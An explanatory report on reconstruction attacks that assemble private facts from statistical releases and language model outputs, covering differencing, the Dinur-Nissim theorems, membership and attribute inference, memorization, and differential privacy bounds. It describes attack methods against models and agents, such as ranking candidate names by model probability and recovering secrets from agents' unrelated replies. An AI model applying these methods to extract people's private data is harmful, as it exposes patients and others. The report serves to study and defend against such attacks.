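# Reconstruction attacks that assemble private facts from language model outputs

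## What a reconstruction attack is

A reconstruction attack recovers private facts about individuals by combining many released answers, none of which states the fact on its own. The answers may be counts in a published table, averages, or a language model's replies. Statisticians faced this problem first. National statistical offices collect census forms and health surveys under a promise of confidentiality, then publish totals from them. The methods that keep those totals from exposing anyone are called statistical disclosure control, or "disclosure avoidance" in US agencies. The same problem now arises for language models because companies and hospitals train them on private text or connect them to private files, then let people question them.

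### From subtraction to systems of equations

The simplest attack is differencing, which means subtracting two published totals that cover the same people except one. The textbook chapter *What is Aggregate?* (2021) gives the example of an employer who can ask the company's health insurer for statistics about the staff. The employer learns that 417 employees who joined before 10 December 2020 have lupus, and that the count for those who joined before 11 December is 418. If only one person started on the 10th, the employer now knows that this person has lupus. A rule against publishing small counts would not prevent this, since both counts are large. A system that reports a running total routinely produces such pairs, even if nobody crafts questions to obtain them.

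People whose own information is in the data can carry out a reconstruction attack too. In an example from an article in ACM Queue, an agency reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35. Either resident can then subtract their own age from the total, 70, to learn the other's.

In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork explains why two defenses fail when applied naively. The first is for the data holder to check each question against all earlier ones and refuse to answer the dangerous ones. This checking is computationally infeasible in general, and a refusal can itself disclose something. The second is to add random noise to each answer. If the noise is fresh each time and averages zero, an attacker can repeat the question and average the responses to estimate the true answer.

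Differencing uses two answers. With more of them the attacker solves a system of equations. Suppose four people each have a secret bit, 1 for carrying some gene and 0 for not carrying it, and an agency releases four sums over pairs:

- x₁ + x₂ = 1
- x₂ + x₃ = 1
- x₁ + x₃ = 2
- x₁ + x₄ = 2

Before the release there are 2⁴ = 16 possible databases. The first sum leaves 8 of them and the second leaves 4. At that point every individual bit is still open, but persons 1 and 3 must have the same bit, since each of them differs from person 2. The third sum then forces x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the fourth forces x₄ = 1. The solution is 1, 0, 1, 1, although no sum names anyone's bit. (The example is so small that it has a shortcut: two bits that add up to 2 must both be 1. Sums over larger groups rarely offer this, and the elimination proceeds in the same way.)

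Other statistics work as constraints too. *What is Aggregate?* gives the example of three men on a toy census block. An attacker who knows only that human ages run from 0 to 122 faces 317,750 possible combinations of ages. Publishing the men's median age, 30, cuts these to 2,883, and publishing the mean as well leaves 31. Noisy figures act as soft constraints, and the attacker looks for the database that best fits them all. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker with enough fairly accurate answers can reconstruct nearly the whole secret column. The US Census Bureau later ran an attack of this kind on its own 2010 tables.

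### Five attacks on one patient

Machine learning papers use several names for related attacks, and one example can show how they differ. A hospital takes an existing language model and trains it further (fine-tuning) on its own clinical notes so that the model can draft discharge letters. One note is about a 52-year-old schoolteacher from a small village who has a nerve disease that affects about one person in 10,000.

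*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already holds the teacher's note, or something close to it, and learns only yes or no. That answer alone can reveal a private fact. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, give the example of a model trained on records of patients with an infectious disease, where being in the data means having been infected. In older work on published statistics, this attack is called tracing.

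*Attribute inference* means using the model and known facts about a person to deduce an unknown one. Here the attacker knows the teacher's age, job and village, and wants the diagnosis. According to OpenDP's *How to use the repository*, some papers also use the term for inferring facts about a whole dataset, such as how common a disease is among one hospital's patients.

*Extraction* means getting the model to output text or values from its training data, such as the teacher's name and telephone number word for word, and it can take just one completion.

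In a *reconstruction* attack, the attacker assembles a private record from several model outputs, none of which contains the whole record. One answer might make a particular village more likely, another might narrow the person's age, and several more might shift the odds among diagnoses. Usage of the term varies. Lukas, Salem and colleagues, in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, use it only for filling in a masked name or address in a sentence the attacker already has, while Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, mean the recovery of an entire training set.

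*Re-identification* means attaching a name to a record that has none. If an attacker has assembled "schoolteacher, 52, this village, this disease", the village school's staff page may supply the name. In the best-known real case, a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" insurance data against the voter roll on birth date, sex and postal code. Reconstruction and re-identification often work in sequence. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes re-identification as linking records on two lists, and notes that a successful reconstruction can provide one of the lists.

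Membership inference can also be used for reconstruction. Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. In principle, an attacker can carry out the search by listing every candidate record, testing each one for membership, and keeping those that pass. Wen and colleagues thought this impractical for images, where the candidates are all possible arrangements of pixels. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that it works if the attacker designs the distribution the training data come from and the membership test almost never flags a record that was not in the data. The second condition is hard to meet because the list of candidates is long. For n training records and a failure probability of order δ, their construction uses n²/δ candidates. With 1,000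 records and δ = 0.01, that is 100 million candidates, so a test that wrongly flags one in a million non-members would still return about 100 false records. Reconstructing a single missing attribute, such as a diagnosis, is far easier because the number of possible values is limited and a much cruder test can rank them.

### Partial answers from a language model

A published table has cells. The equivalent for a language model is less obvious, because the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

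Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) · Pr(w₂ | w₁) · … · Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Some interfaces show these probabilities, and each one is a numerical answer that depends, perhaps very slightly, on the training data. Other interfaces show only text. Each sampled completion is a random draw from the same distribution, so an attacker who draws many times can estimate the probabilities from the frequencies, just as an attacker can average repeated answers to reduce the noise in a statistic.

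Ranking candidates is often more useful to an attacker than generating free text. Lukas and colleagues take a sentence with a gap, insert each candidate name in turn, and rank the names by the probability the model assigns to the completed sentence. The attack succeeds if the true sentence gets a slightly higher probability than the false ones, even if the model would not produce the name unprompted.

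Refusals can also reveal private information. If a hospital assistant says "no record found" for strangers and "that information is confidential" for patients, the second reply confirms that the person is a patient. Agents, which are models that read files, call other software and write messages on someone's behalf, can reveal private facts without stating them. An agent's reply about a free afternoon next week may depend on a clinic appointment that it does not mention. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* by giving models secret numbers and instructions to protect them. The models refused direct requests, but for most of the eight commercial models, replies to ordinary, unrelated requests still carried enough information to recover short secrets far more often than chance. Searching each reply for the secret itself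 would not detect this leak.

Each piece of weak evidence of this sort multiplies the odds. Suppose each answer an attacker collects is twice as likely if the teacher has the nerve disease as if she does not. One such answer raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, which few people would call a leak. Ten multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise the probability to about 9%, and fourteen raise it to about 62%. This calculation assumes that errors in the answers are independent. One model's replies to rewordings of the same question often share errors, so the real gain per question is likely to be smaller.

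All of these attacks need only black-box access, which means the attacker can ask the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with probabilities attached. Other attacks use gradients, the numerical corrections that participants exchange when they train a model jointly, or require access to the hardware the model runs on. Those attacks exploit different leaks and call for different defences, and this report does not cover them.

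### Where the private fact lies

An attacker could get the teacher's diagnosis from three sources. The first is the model's training data, as in the fine-tuning case. The second is a document or database that the model can read when it answers, such as the hospital's appointment system or an agent's memory of earlier conversations. The third is the teacher's own public posts over the years, such as one about a prescription, one about a specialist's waiting room and one about a symptom. A model with enough general medical knowledge may infer the diagnosis from those posts even though nobody has leaked a file.

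Research has concentrated on the training data. *Position* (2025) argues that this focus is too narrow and neglects other risks, including inference, the aggregation of context and autonomous agents. Where the private facts are held limits which defences can work. Adding noise during training, usually with DP-SGD, can protect the clinical notes the model learned from, but not a database the model opens afterwards. Similarly, removing the teacher's posts from the training data doesn't help if the attacker pastes them into the question.

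*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, finds that the material agents read is least protected against two risks. The first is compositional leakage, where a private fact emerges only when several individually harmless answers are combined. The second is inference across separate sessions. Of the governance mechanisms the survey reviews, only information-flow control, which restricts where each piece of data may travel, covers both.

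### Why success rates need a baseline

An attacker who guesses that nobody has the nerve disease is right 99.99% of the time without using the model. The baseline is this chance of guessing the secret from what the attacker already knows, without the release. Only success above the baseline counts as leakage from the release. The baseline depends on the attacker, since someone who knows that the teacher attends a neurology clinic starts with a much higher probability that she has the disease than someone who knows only her age.

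Salem and colleagues put success on a common scale. If an attacker guesses correctly with probability P and the baseline is G, the advantage is

(P − G) / (1 − G)

which is 0 for an attacker who gains nothing and 1 for one who is always right. Take ten equally common diagnoses, so that G = 0.1. An attacker who picks the right one 40% of the time has an advantage of about 0.33. The same 40% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would be worse than tossing a coin. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the plain difference P − G, here 0.3, so two papers can report different "advantages" for the same attack.

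Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of attacks on rare secrets. The blanket guess that scores 99.99% finds no patients, and an attack that finds half of all patients with no false alarms would score only 0.005 percentage points higher. The share of true cases an attack identifies at a low rate of false alarms is a more informative measure.

Even an attack that beats the baseline may not show that the person's own data leaked. In Dwork's example, someone knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even if he is not in it. Similarly, a study showing that smoking causes cancer changes what an insurer believes about every known smoker, including those who took no part. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues do not count such inferences as privacy attacks,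 because the purpose of statistics is to reveal facts about the population. A fine-tuned model may learn from thousands of notes that a certain drug goes with a certain disease. Anyone who knows that the teacher takes the drug can then infer that she probably has the disease, and could have inferred it from a model trained without her note. To isolate what her note revealed, one has to compare the model trained with it to one trained without it.

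### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) turns this comparison into a requirement. In words: adding or removing one unit of data, such as one patient's note, may change the probability of any output only by a bounded factor. Formally, a randomized procedure M, which could be a table generator or a whole training run, satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and every set S of possible outputs,

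Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold whether the note is added or removed. Epsilon (ε) bounds the factor, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that bound. DP is a property of the procedure, so it cannot be determined from a single output. Dwork and Roth (2014) stress in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that DP is also a definition, which many different algorithms can meet with more or less accuracy.

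Suppose an output has a 1% chance of appearing when the teacher's note is absent, and ignore δ. With ε = 0.1, the chance when the note is present is at most about 1.1%, and with ε = 1 it is at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the chance can grow by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the inequality alone permits a jump from 1% to certainty. Yet values below 10 are a common rule of thumb in deep learning. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the usual ways of translating ε into risk are too pessimistic, and they cite experiments in which even ε above 10 stopped practical reconstruction attacks. Their example is the state-level data of the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, while their tighter analysis limits the gain to 52. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the bound falls to almost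 nothing, partly because guessing that no one has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves only 0.01 of a percentage point to gain.

The guarantee also depends on the unit of privacy, which may be one sequence of tokens, one document, or everything that comes from one person. If the unit is a note and the teacher's diagnosis appears in ten notes, the bound for all ten together (with δ = 0) is a factor of e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 for ε = 1. Making the patient the unit solves this problem if the hospital can tell which notes are hers, but it doesn't help in a case that Lukas and colleagues raise, where the same sensitive fact about one person appears in several other people's messages. DP then protects each writer's contribution, but the model may still disclose the fact they all wrote about.

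## Theorems on when answers give away the data

The sums in the four-person example above were exact. A data holder can instead round its counts or add noise to them, and enough error in each answer might keep every individual bit hidden. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how much error this takes, which depends on how many questions the attacker can ask.

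### Noisy counts and secret bits

In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people. A query selects a subset of the people and asks how many of them have bit 1. The data holder's answer may be off by up to some number E, and the result holds even if the data holder chooses the errors to mislead. The attacker knows which people each query covers but none of the bits, and tries to guess as many bits as possible. The baseline is tossing a coin for each person, which gets about half of the bits right.

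Suppose the attacker has an answer to every query, one for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. The attacker looks for a candidate database, a list of n guessed bits, whose count for each subset is within E of the published answer. At least one such candidate exists, because the true database meets this condition. The theorem is that every such candidate has the wrong bit for at most 4E people.

Any candidate with too many errors is ruled out by some query. Suppose a candidate assigns 0 to more than 2E people whose true bit is 1. Since the attacker has asked every query, one of them covers exactly those people. The true count for that query is more than 2E, so the published answer is more than E. The candidate's count is 0, which is more than E away from the published answer, so the candidate fails. The same argument works in reverse when the candidate assigns 1 to people whose true bit is 0. A candidate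 that passes therefore has at most 2E errors of each kind. The attacker doesn't need to know which query rules out which candidate, because they have the answers to all the queries.

With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right. *What is Aggregate?* concludes that a data holder who wants to keep every attacker below 60% accuracy must give some answer that is off by at least a tenth of the number of people, which is too much for most uses of the data.

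Nobody can ask 2ⁿ questions about 1,000 people, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim's other result needs only about n questions, but the answers have to be more accurate. The attacker now picks the subsets at random, including each person with probability one half. A random query is weaker evidence against a bad candidate than the tailor-made one, because the people the candidate wrongly counts partly offset those it wrongly omits. If the candidate is wrong about m people, its count typically differs from the true one by on the order of √m or more. A random query is therefore likely to rule out the candidate only if √m is several times larger than E.

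In the textbook chapter's proof, each random query has at least a one in ten chance of ruling out a candidate that is wrong about at least 256E² people. With 20n queries, the chance that such a candidate passes them all is at most (9/10)²⁰ⁿ, which is less than 2⁻²ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is below 2⁻ⁿ. The attacker can therefore choose any candidate that passes and be almost certain that it is wrong about fewer than 256E² people.

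This bound is useful only if 256E² is well below n, which requires E to be well below √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000. If answers are off by at most 10, the attacker can recover more than 97% of the bits. If answers can be off by 100, the bound exceeds a million and guarantees nothing, although the chapter notes that a more careful proof would improve the constants considerably.

### A small noisy example

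Checking all 2ⁿ candidates takes too long when n is large, even if the attacker has only a few thousand answers. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, avoids this search. The attacker lets each person's bit be any fraction between 0 and 1, finds the fractions that minimize the largest disagreement with the published answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. The running time grows only polynomially with n.

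Four patients attend a clinic. A is the 52-year-old schoolteacher from the earlier example and the only teacher among them. B is a 60-year-old man from her village, C is a 45-year-old woman from elsewhere, and D is a 30-year-old woman from the village. A and C have the nerve disease. The attacker knows everything except the diagnoses and asks five questions of the form "how many patients who … have the disease?" The clinic adds noise of up to 0.2 to each count.

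| Patients who … | Covers | True count | Published count | Fitted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are over 40 | A, B, C | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| live in the village | A, B, D | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| are women | A, C, D | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| are not teachers | B, C, D | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| are women living in the village | A, D | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

No set of values matches all five published counts. The first four add up to 6.0 and cover each patient three times, so the total is 2.0. Subtracting the count that leaves out A (1.2) gives A a value of 0.8. Likewise, B gets 0.2, C gets 0.9 and D gets 0.1. A and D then add up to 0.9, but the clinic published 1.2 for that pair. The linear program spreads this discrepancy over all five counts. Its solution, A = 0.9, B = 0.1, C = 0.8 and D = 0.2, misses each count by exactly 0.1, and any other values miss at least one count by more. Rounding these values gives the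 true diagnoses, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

### Queries that name nobody

Each of these questions applies one rule to everybody and mentions no patient. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates the whole model in this form, where a query is a rule about known attributes and the attacker cannot target a person by name. The attack still works because people's attributes differ. "Not a teacher" leaves out A because of her job. A is included in all five questions but the fourth, and no other patient has that pattern. If two patients had identical attributes, they would share a pattern, and the attacker could learn only how many of the two are ill. In real records, a few attributes such as block, age and sex often make a person unique.

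The proof uses random rules, which would look strange as questions about real data, but ordinary questions can also work. Cohen and colleagues cite results for counts over combinations of a few attributes, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Statistical agencies publish such cross-tabulations, including in the census. Histograms and counts of people above or below a threshold are safer, because a data holder can achieve differential privacy for them with errors well under √n.

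According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker can in principle reconstruct the data even if only 51% of the answers are accurate to within a small error and the rest are arbitrarily wrong. An efficient version of the attack works if 75% are that accurate. Occasional large errors are therefore a poor defence, even if the attacker cannot tell which answers contain them.

### Where the square root comes from

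If the n people are a random sample from a larger population, counts about them already differ from the population's figures by an amount on the order of √n. An analyst who cares about the population loses little accuracy if the data holder adds noise smaller than that. But the efficient attack also works when the noise is that small.

*What is Aggregate?* uses sampling again to show that the attack cannot tolerate much more noise. Suppose the data holder draws a random sample a fifth the size of the database, computes every count from the sample and multiplies by five. For k queries the errors are on the order of √(n log k), only slightly above √n when k is about 20n. The answers contain nothing about people outside the sample, so an attacker has to guess their bits and gets at least 40% of the column wrong on average. This prevents reconstruction as the theorem defines it, but people in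 the sample have no protection, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that preventing reconstruction is not enough to preserve privacy. They add that membership inference can succeed even when the errors are well above √n.

A data holder can also limit the number of questions. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim read the 2003 result as meaning that either the total number of queries stays sub-linear in the size of the database, or the necessary noise makes the database "almost useless". They thought such a limit was becoming realistic as databases grew. But the limit has to cover the combined queries of everyone who might pool their answers, and a public website cannot easily tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

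Dwork and Roth summarized these results as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way." The phrase comes from their textbook on differential privacy, but they say in a footnote that the law applies to every technique for private data analysis. A data holder can choose which answers to make inaccurate and how to limit the questions, but no method can answer everything accurately and keep the data private.

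### Why a model might have to memorize

Unlike an agency that sets out to publish facts about its data, the developer of a model mostly wants good performance on new inputs. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that on many kinds of data, a model loses accuracy if it learns only general patterns and doesn't memorize individual records.

His argument starts from long-tailed data, in which a few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into subpopulations that differ in species, angle and background. In a training set of n pictures, many of these subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all bird pictures, learning from its one example improves overall accuracy by on the order of 1/n. If it is far rarer, the example is an outlier and learning from it gains almost nothing. An algorithm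 cannot tell from one picture which case it is, so if it skips the outliers, it will also skip useful examples. In a long-tailed distribution, those useful examples add up to a substantial share of the data.

Feldman defines memorization by comparing two training runs. For an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ in a dataset S,

mem = Pr[model trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

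A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data. In a bird classifier, the label is a category and is rarely private, but in a language model the label is the next token. If the teacher's note reads "diagnosis:" followed by the name of the disease, that name is the label, and memorizing it means storing her diagnosis.

Feldman also calculated how much accuracy a model loses by not memorizing. For n = 50,000 examples from a universe of 50,000 items with Zipf frequencies (the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i), he found that each example the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. About 17% of the sample consists of items seen once, so a model that does not fit them would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy, where the best possible error is about 15%.

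Those figures no longer have a valid proof, because *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2026) gives a counterexample to the theorem behind them. Feldman's formula estimates how common an item is from the number of times it appears in the sample, but the learning algorithm also sees the counts of all the other items, which carry further information. In a case with three items and three draws, the formula gives 0.3317 as the minimum added error from misjudging an item seen once, but the actual value can be 0.3302. This small gap is enough to refute a claimed lower bound. In another family of cases, the formula overstates the added error by a factor of about 1,235 with 32 draws, and the factor grows exponentially with more draws. These cases are contrived, because the frequencies change with the sample size, the algorithm errs only on increasingly rare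 samples, and both the claimed and the actual added error shrink towards zero.

The core of Feldman's argument still holds. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that getting a training example wrong raises the expected error by exactly the probability, given the whole sample, that the same item comes up again. The size of these probabilities is still an open question for Zipf distributions and other realistic long tails. The 7-point figure could still be right, but their counterexamples show that it would need a different derivation.

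Experiments support the qualitative claim. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports on an image classifier trained on a version of the ImageNet collection in which some classes have few pictures. When the researchers added a penalty that suppresses memorization, the classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose. The penalty was very strong, so it may have hindered the rare classes in other ways too. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists earlier confirmations of Feldman's theory for images and text.

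### From labels to whole records

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) goes beyond labels, which are only part of a record. It constructs prediction tasks in which every reasonably accurate model must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, including details that are useless for the task. One of these tasks is next-symbol prediction, an abstraction of language modelling. According to the survey, it is unclear how far such constructions carry over to typical datasets.

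More data reduces the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) consider a model that must recognize members of a cluster, such as notes about one kind of patient, after seeing k examples with d features each. They measure how much information the model holds about those examples beyond what it holds about the cluster in general. If the cluster has a Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, any model that does clearly better than chance must hold on the order of d/k bits. With 10,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 bits after one example and 1,000 after ten. If the members of a cluster instead agree exactly on a few features, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/2²ᵏ, and is about 156 bits after three examples.

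Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the possible next tokens. A language model represents contexts as points in space, where contexts with similar meanings form clusters. Many of these clusters have only a few members in the training data. A model trained on a hospital's notes would need to memorize little about each patient in the thousands of records about high blood pressure. It would need to memorize the most from the one note about a village teacher with a rare nerve disease, who is also the patient outsiders could most easily identify.

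These are bounds on what a model's weights contain. They do not show that anyone can get the information out by asking questions.

### Testing every candidate

Levi and Dagan get from stored information to recovered records with the reduction described earlier, which runs a membership test on n²/δ candidates. For example, suppose the training set has n = 100 records and the acceptable failure probability is on the order of δ = 0.01. The attacker draws up a list of 100²/0.01 = 1,000,000 candidate records. The training set consists of 100 random draws from that list, and the attacker runs the membership test on the trained model once for each candidate.

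The list has to be long so that the 100 draws rarely include the same record twice. With a million candidates, the probability of any repeat is about half a percent. But a longer list also gives the test more chances to raise a false alarm. To have about a 99% chance of returning only genuine training records, the attack needs a test with a false-positive rate near δ²/n² = 0.0001/10,000, or one in 100 million. At that rate, a million candidates produce about 0.01 false alarms in total. If the test also flags 60% of true members, the attacker gets about 60 of the 100 records and, almost certainly, nothing else. Verifying a false-positive rate that low would take hundreds of millions of trials on non-members.

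The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any test that meets the conditions, but it assumes that the attacker designs the distribution the training data come from. In effect, the attacker starts with a list that is certain to contain every training record, and nobody has such a list of all the clinical notes a hospital might write.

Levi and Dagan combine the reduction with an existing result on membership inference for convex optimization, a class of learning problems in which every local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. For these problems, they prove that if an algorithm trained on the usual number of examples is accurate on all distributions, then on at least one of them an attacker can reconstruct a constant fraction of its training set. The attack runs in polynomial time even though the set of possible records is exponentially large. The proof requires records with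 at least about n⁸ dimensions, which for n = 100 is 10¹⁶ before constants and logarithms. The result does not cover neural networks, because their training is not convex.

Part of the assumption is unavoidable, because the dangerous distribution has to depend on the algorithm. If somebody fixed and announced one supposedly dangerous distribution, a developer could modify any algorithm to output a precomputed answer when the training data look like that distribution and to train as usual otherwise. Given somewhat more data, this hybrid would stay accurate everywhere and reveal practically nothing on the announced distribution. Levi and Dagan state that their results are worst-case and do not show that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable.

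### Prompts as queries

The Dinur-Nissim theorems apply directly to language model systems that answer counting questions from a database. Suppose a hospital's assistant looks up its counts in a database of 10,000 patients. The assistant is then a data holder in the theorems' sense, even though the questions are in plain English. If its counts are off by at most two, 200,000 suitably varied questions are enough to recover all but about 1,000 of the secret bits. The assistant's mistakes offer little protection, because the attack still works when a minority of the answers are wildly wrong.

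The theorem is harder to apply to private facts in the training data. The closest match would be a crude language model that predicts the next word purely by counting. Given a description of a patient, it would look up the training notes that fit the description and return the share that mention the disease. If it returned 0.15 and the attacker knew that 20 notes fit, the attacker could work out that 3 of them mention the disease. Each prompt to this model would be a query, with the description as its rule, and the answers would be exact.

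In a neural network, every training example adjusts the same weights instead of adding to a separate count. The probability the model assigns to a disease in one village therefore depends on notes about patients elsewhere, all the data it was trained on before fine-tuning and the order of training. The attacker in the clinic example could write down equations because they knew which patients each count covered. An attacker here doesn't know how much each record contributes to an answer, so they have no system of equations to solve.

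The error E has no clear counterpart either. A language model is trained to predict text, and a probability of 0.15 may come from the local notes or from general medical knowledge. One could define the error as the gap between the model's probability and the share of matching notes, but that gap would be systematic, so repeating the prompt would not average it away. If the interface shows only text, the attacker also has to estimate the probability from samples. When the probability is near one half, estimating a count among 10,000 records to within about 10, a tenth of √n, takes around 250,000 sampled replies per question.

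For these reasons, no theorem yet gives a square-root-of-n threshold for chatbots, where n is the number of records. Proving one would require a description of how training turns records into outputs that is precise enough to work backwards from, a proof that realistic prompts respond to sufficiently different combinations of records, and a definition of accuracy for which n is the appropriate scale. The lack of a theorem does not show that models are safe. All answers from a trained model come from the same fixed weights, so in principle the size of the weights limits what an attacker can learn, but that limit is far too high to protect the records. One secret bit for each of 10,000 patients takes up 1,250 bytes, while a model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes.

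## Theorems on what differential privacy prevents

Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model's answers can leak far more tightly than the size of its weights does. If the training run satisfies DP, the guarantee covers the weights and anything later computed from them.

### Prompts after training

Researchers call this property post-processing. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes with DP. An attacker asks the model a million questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and combines the replies into a guess about the schoolteacher's diagnosis. This procedure turns each possible model into a guess, and some set of models leads to the guess "nerve disease". The DP inequality holds for every set of possible models, including this one. So the probability of that guess when the teacher's note is in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability when it is not,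 plus δ, however many questions the attacker asks. If the replies involve random sampling, the same argument applies to each outcome of the random draws, and averaging over them preserves the inequality.

*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that the guarantee assumes nothing about the attacker, so it holds even against someone with unlimited computing power and other datasets. Each further answer in the Dinur-Nissim attack added a constraint on the true data, but further answers from a model trained with differential privacy only describe the model more precisely, and the model is itself the noisy release. An attacker who downloads the weights has everything that prompts could reveal, and the same ε still applies.

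The condition is that the procedure does not access the private data again. An assistant that opens the teacher's file to answer a question violates this condition.

### Answers computed afresh

When a system uses the private data again for each answer, the privacy losses add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of DP. Composition means that if several independent analyses of the same people's data each satisfy DP, then together they also satisfy it, but with a larger ε.

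Suppose the hospital's assistant answers counting questions from the patient database and adds fresh noise each time, with ε = 0.1 per answer. Removing the teacher's record changes the probability of any one answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Because the noise is independent, the factors for separate answers multiply. For 50 answers the combined factor can reach (e^0.1)⁵⁰ = e⁵, or about 148, so the total ε is 5. Any δs add up too. After the 200,000 questions in the database attack described earlier, the total ε would be 20,000, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

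Simple addition is pessimistic for a long series of answers, because the noise rarely favours the attacker in every one. A finer theorem gives a total that grows more slowly, at first roughly with the square root of the number of answers, if a small extra δ is allowed. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 and an extra δ of one in a million, the total is about 27 instead of 100. It still grows, so the system needs a budget. Once the budget is used up, the system may only repeat old answers, which adds nothing to the total, by post-processing.

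Retraining on the same data also adds to the total ε. If the hospital trains a new model on the same notes every month with ε = 1, the total for someone who compares a year's models is up to 12. If a disease registry publishes DP statistics about the same patients, its ε is added too, even if the hospital and the registry don't know of each other's releases.

### How much an attacker can gain

The DP inequality compares two training runs, but a patient wants to know how likely someone is to learn her secret. To bound that probability using the inequality, let the baseline κ (kappa) be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret without the release, and assume δ = 0 for now.

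If the teacher's note is not in the training data, the model contains nothing about her secret beyond what is already included in the baseline, so every strategy succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the note can raise the probability of guessing any particular value by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of success, averaged over the possible values of the secret, is therefore at most e^ε · κ.

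For large κ this product exceeds 1 and says nothing, but the inequality also applies to failure. Without the note, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − κ. Adding the note can shrink this by a factor of at most e^ε, so the attacker still fails with probability at least e^(−ε)(1 − κ). Together, the two limits give

P(success) ≤ min( e^ε · κ , 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ) )

| Secret | Baseline | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
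|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit number | 0.0001% | 0.00016% | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| One of ten equally likely diagnoses | 10% | 16.5% | 27.2% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| Evenly balanced yes or no | 50% | 69.7% | 81.6% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 5, the six-digit number is safe for most purposes, but the theorem guarantees almost no protection for the diagnosis. Reconstruction attacks on personal attributes mostly target guessable secrets, so a value of ε that stops attackers from recovering random numbers may give these secrets no provable protection.

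In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) calculated how small ε has to be to protect different kinds of secrets. They required the attacker's advantage, on the scale (P − G)/(1 − G) introduced earlier, to stay at or below 0.05 even for the most guessable secret of each kind, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The largest ε that meets this requirement is 17.8 for random nine-digit numbers, 2.37 for names in the public Enron emails, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords that people choose, because a few, such as 123456789, are so popular. A theorem guarantees protection at these values. In a test on a small language model, a real attack at ε = 10 did much worse than the bound allows.

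Swanberg and colleagues use a version of DP that compares the teacher's note with a different note in its place, instead of with no note at all. Under that version the bound is tighter:

P(success) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

For the diagnosis, this gives 94.3% at ε = 5 and 15.5% at ε = 0.5. Replacing a note amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with a given ε for adding or removing notes may have up to twice that ε for replacing them.

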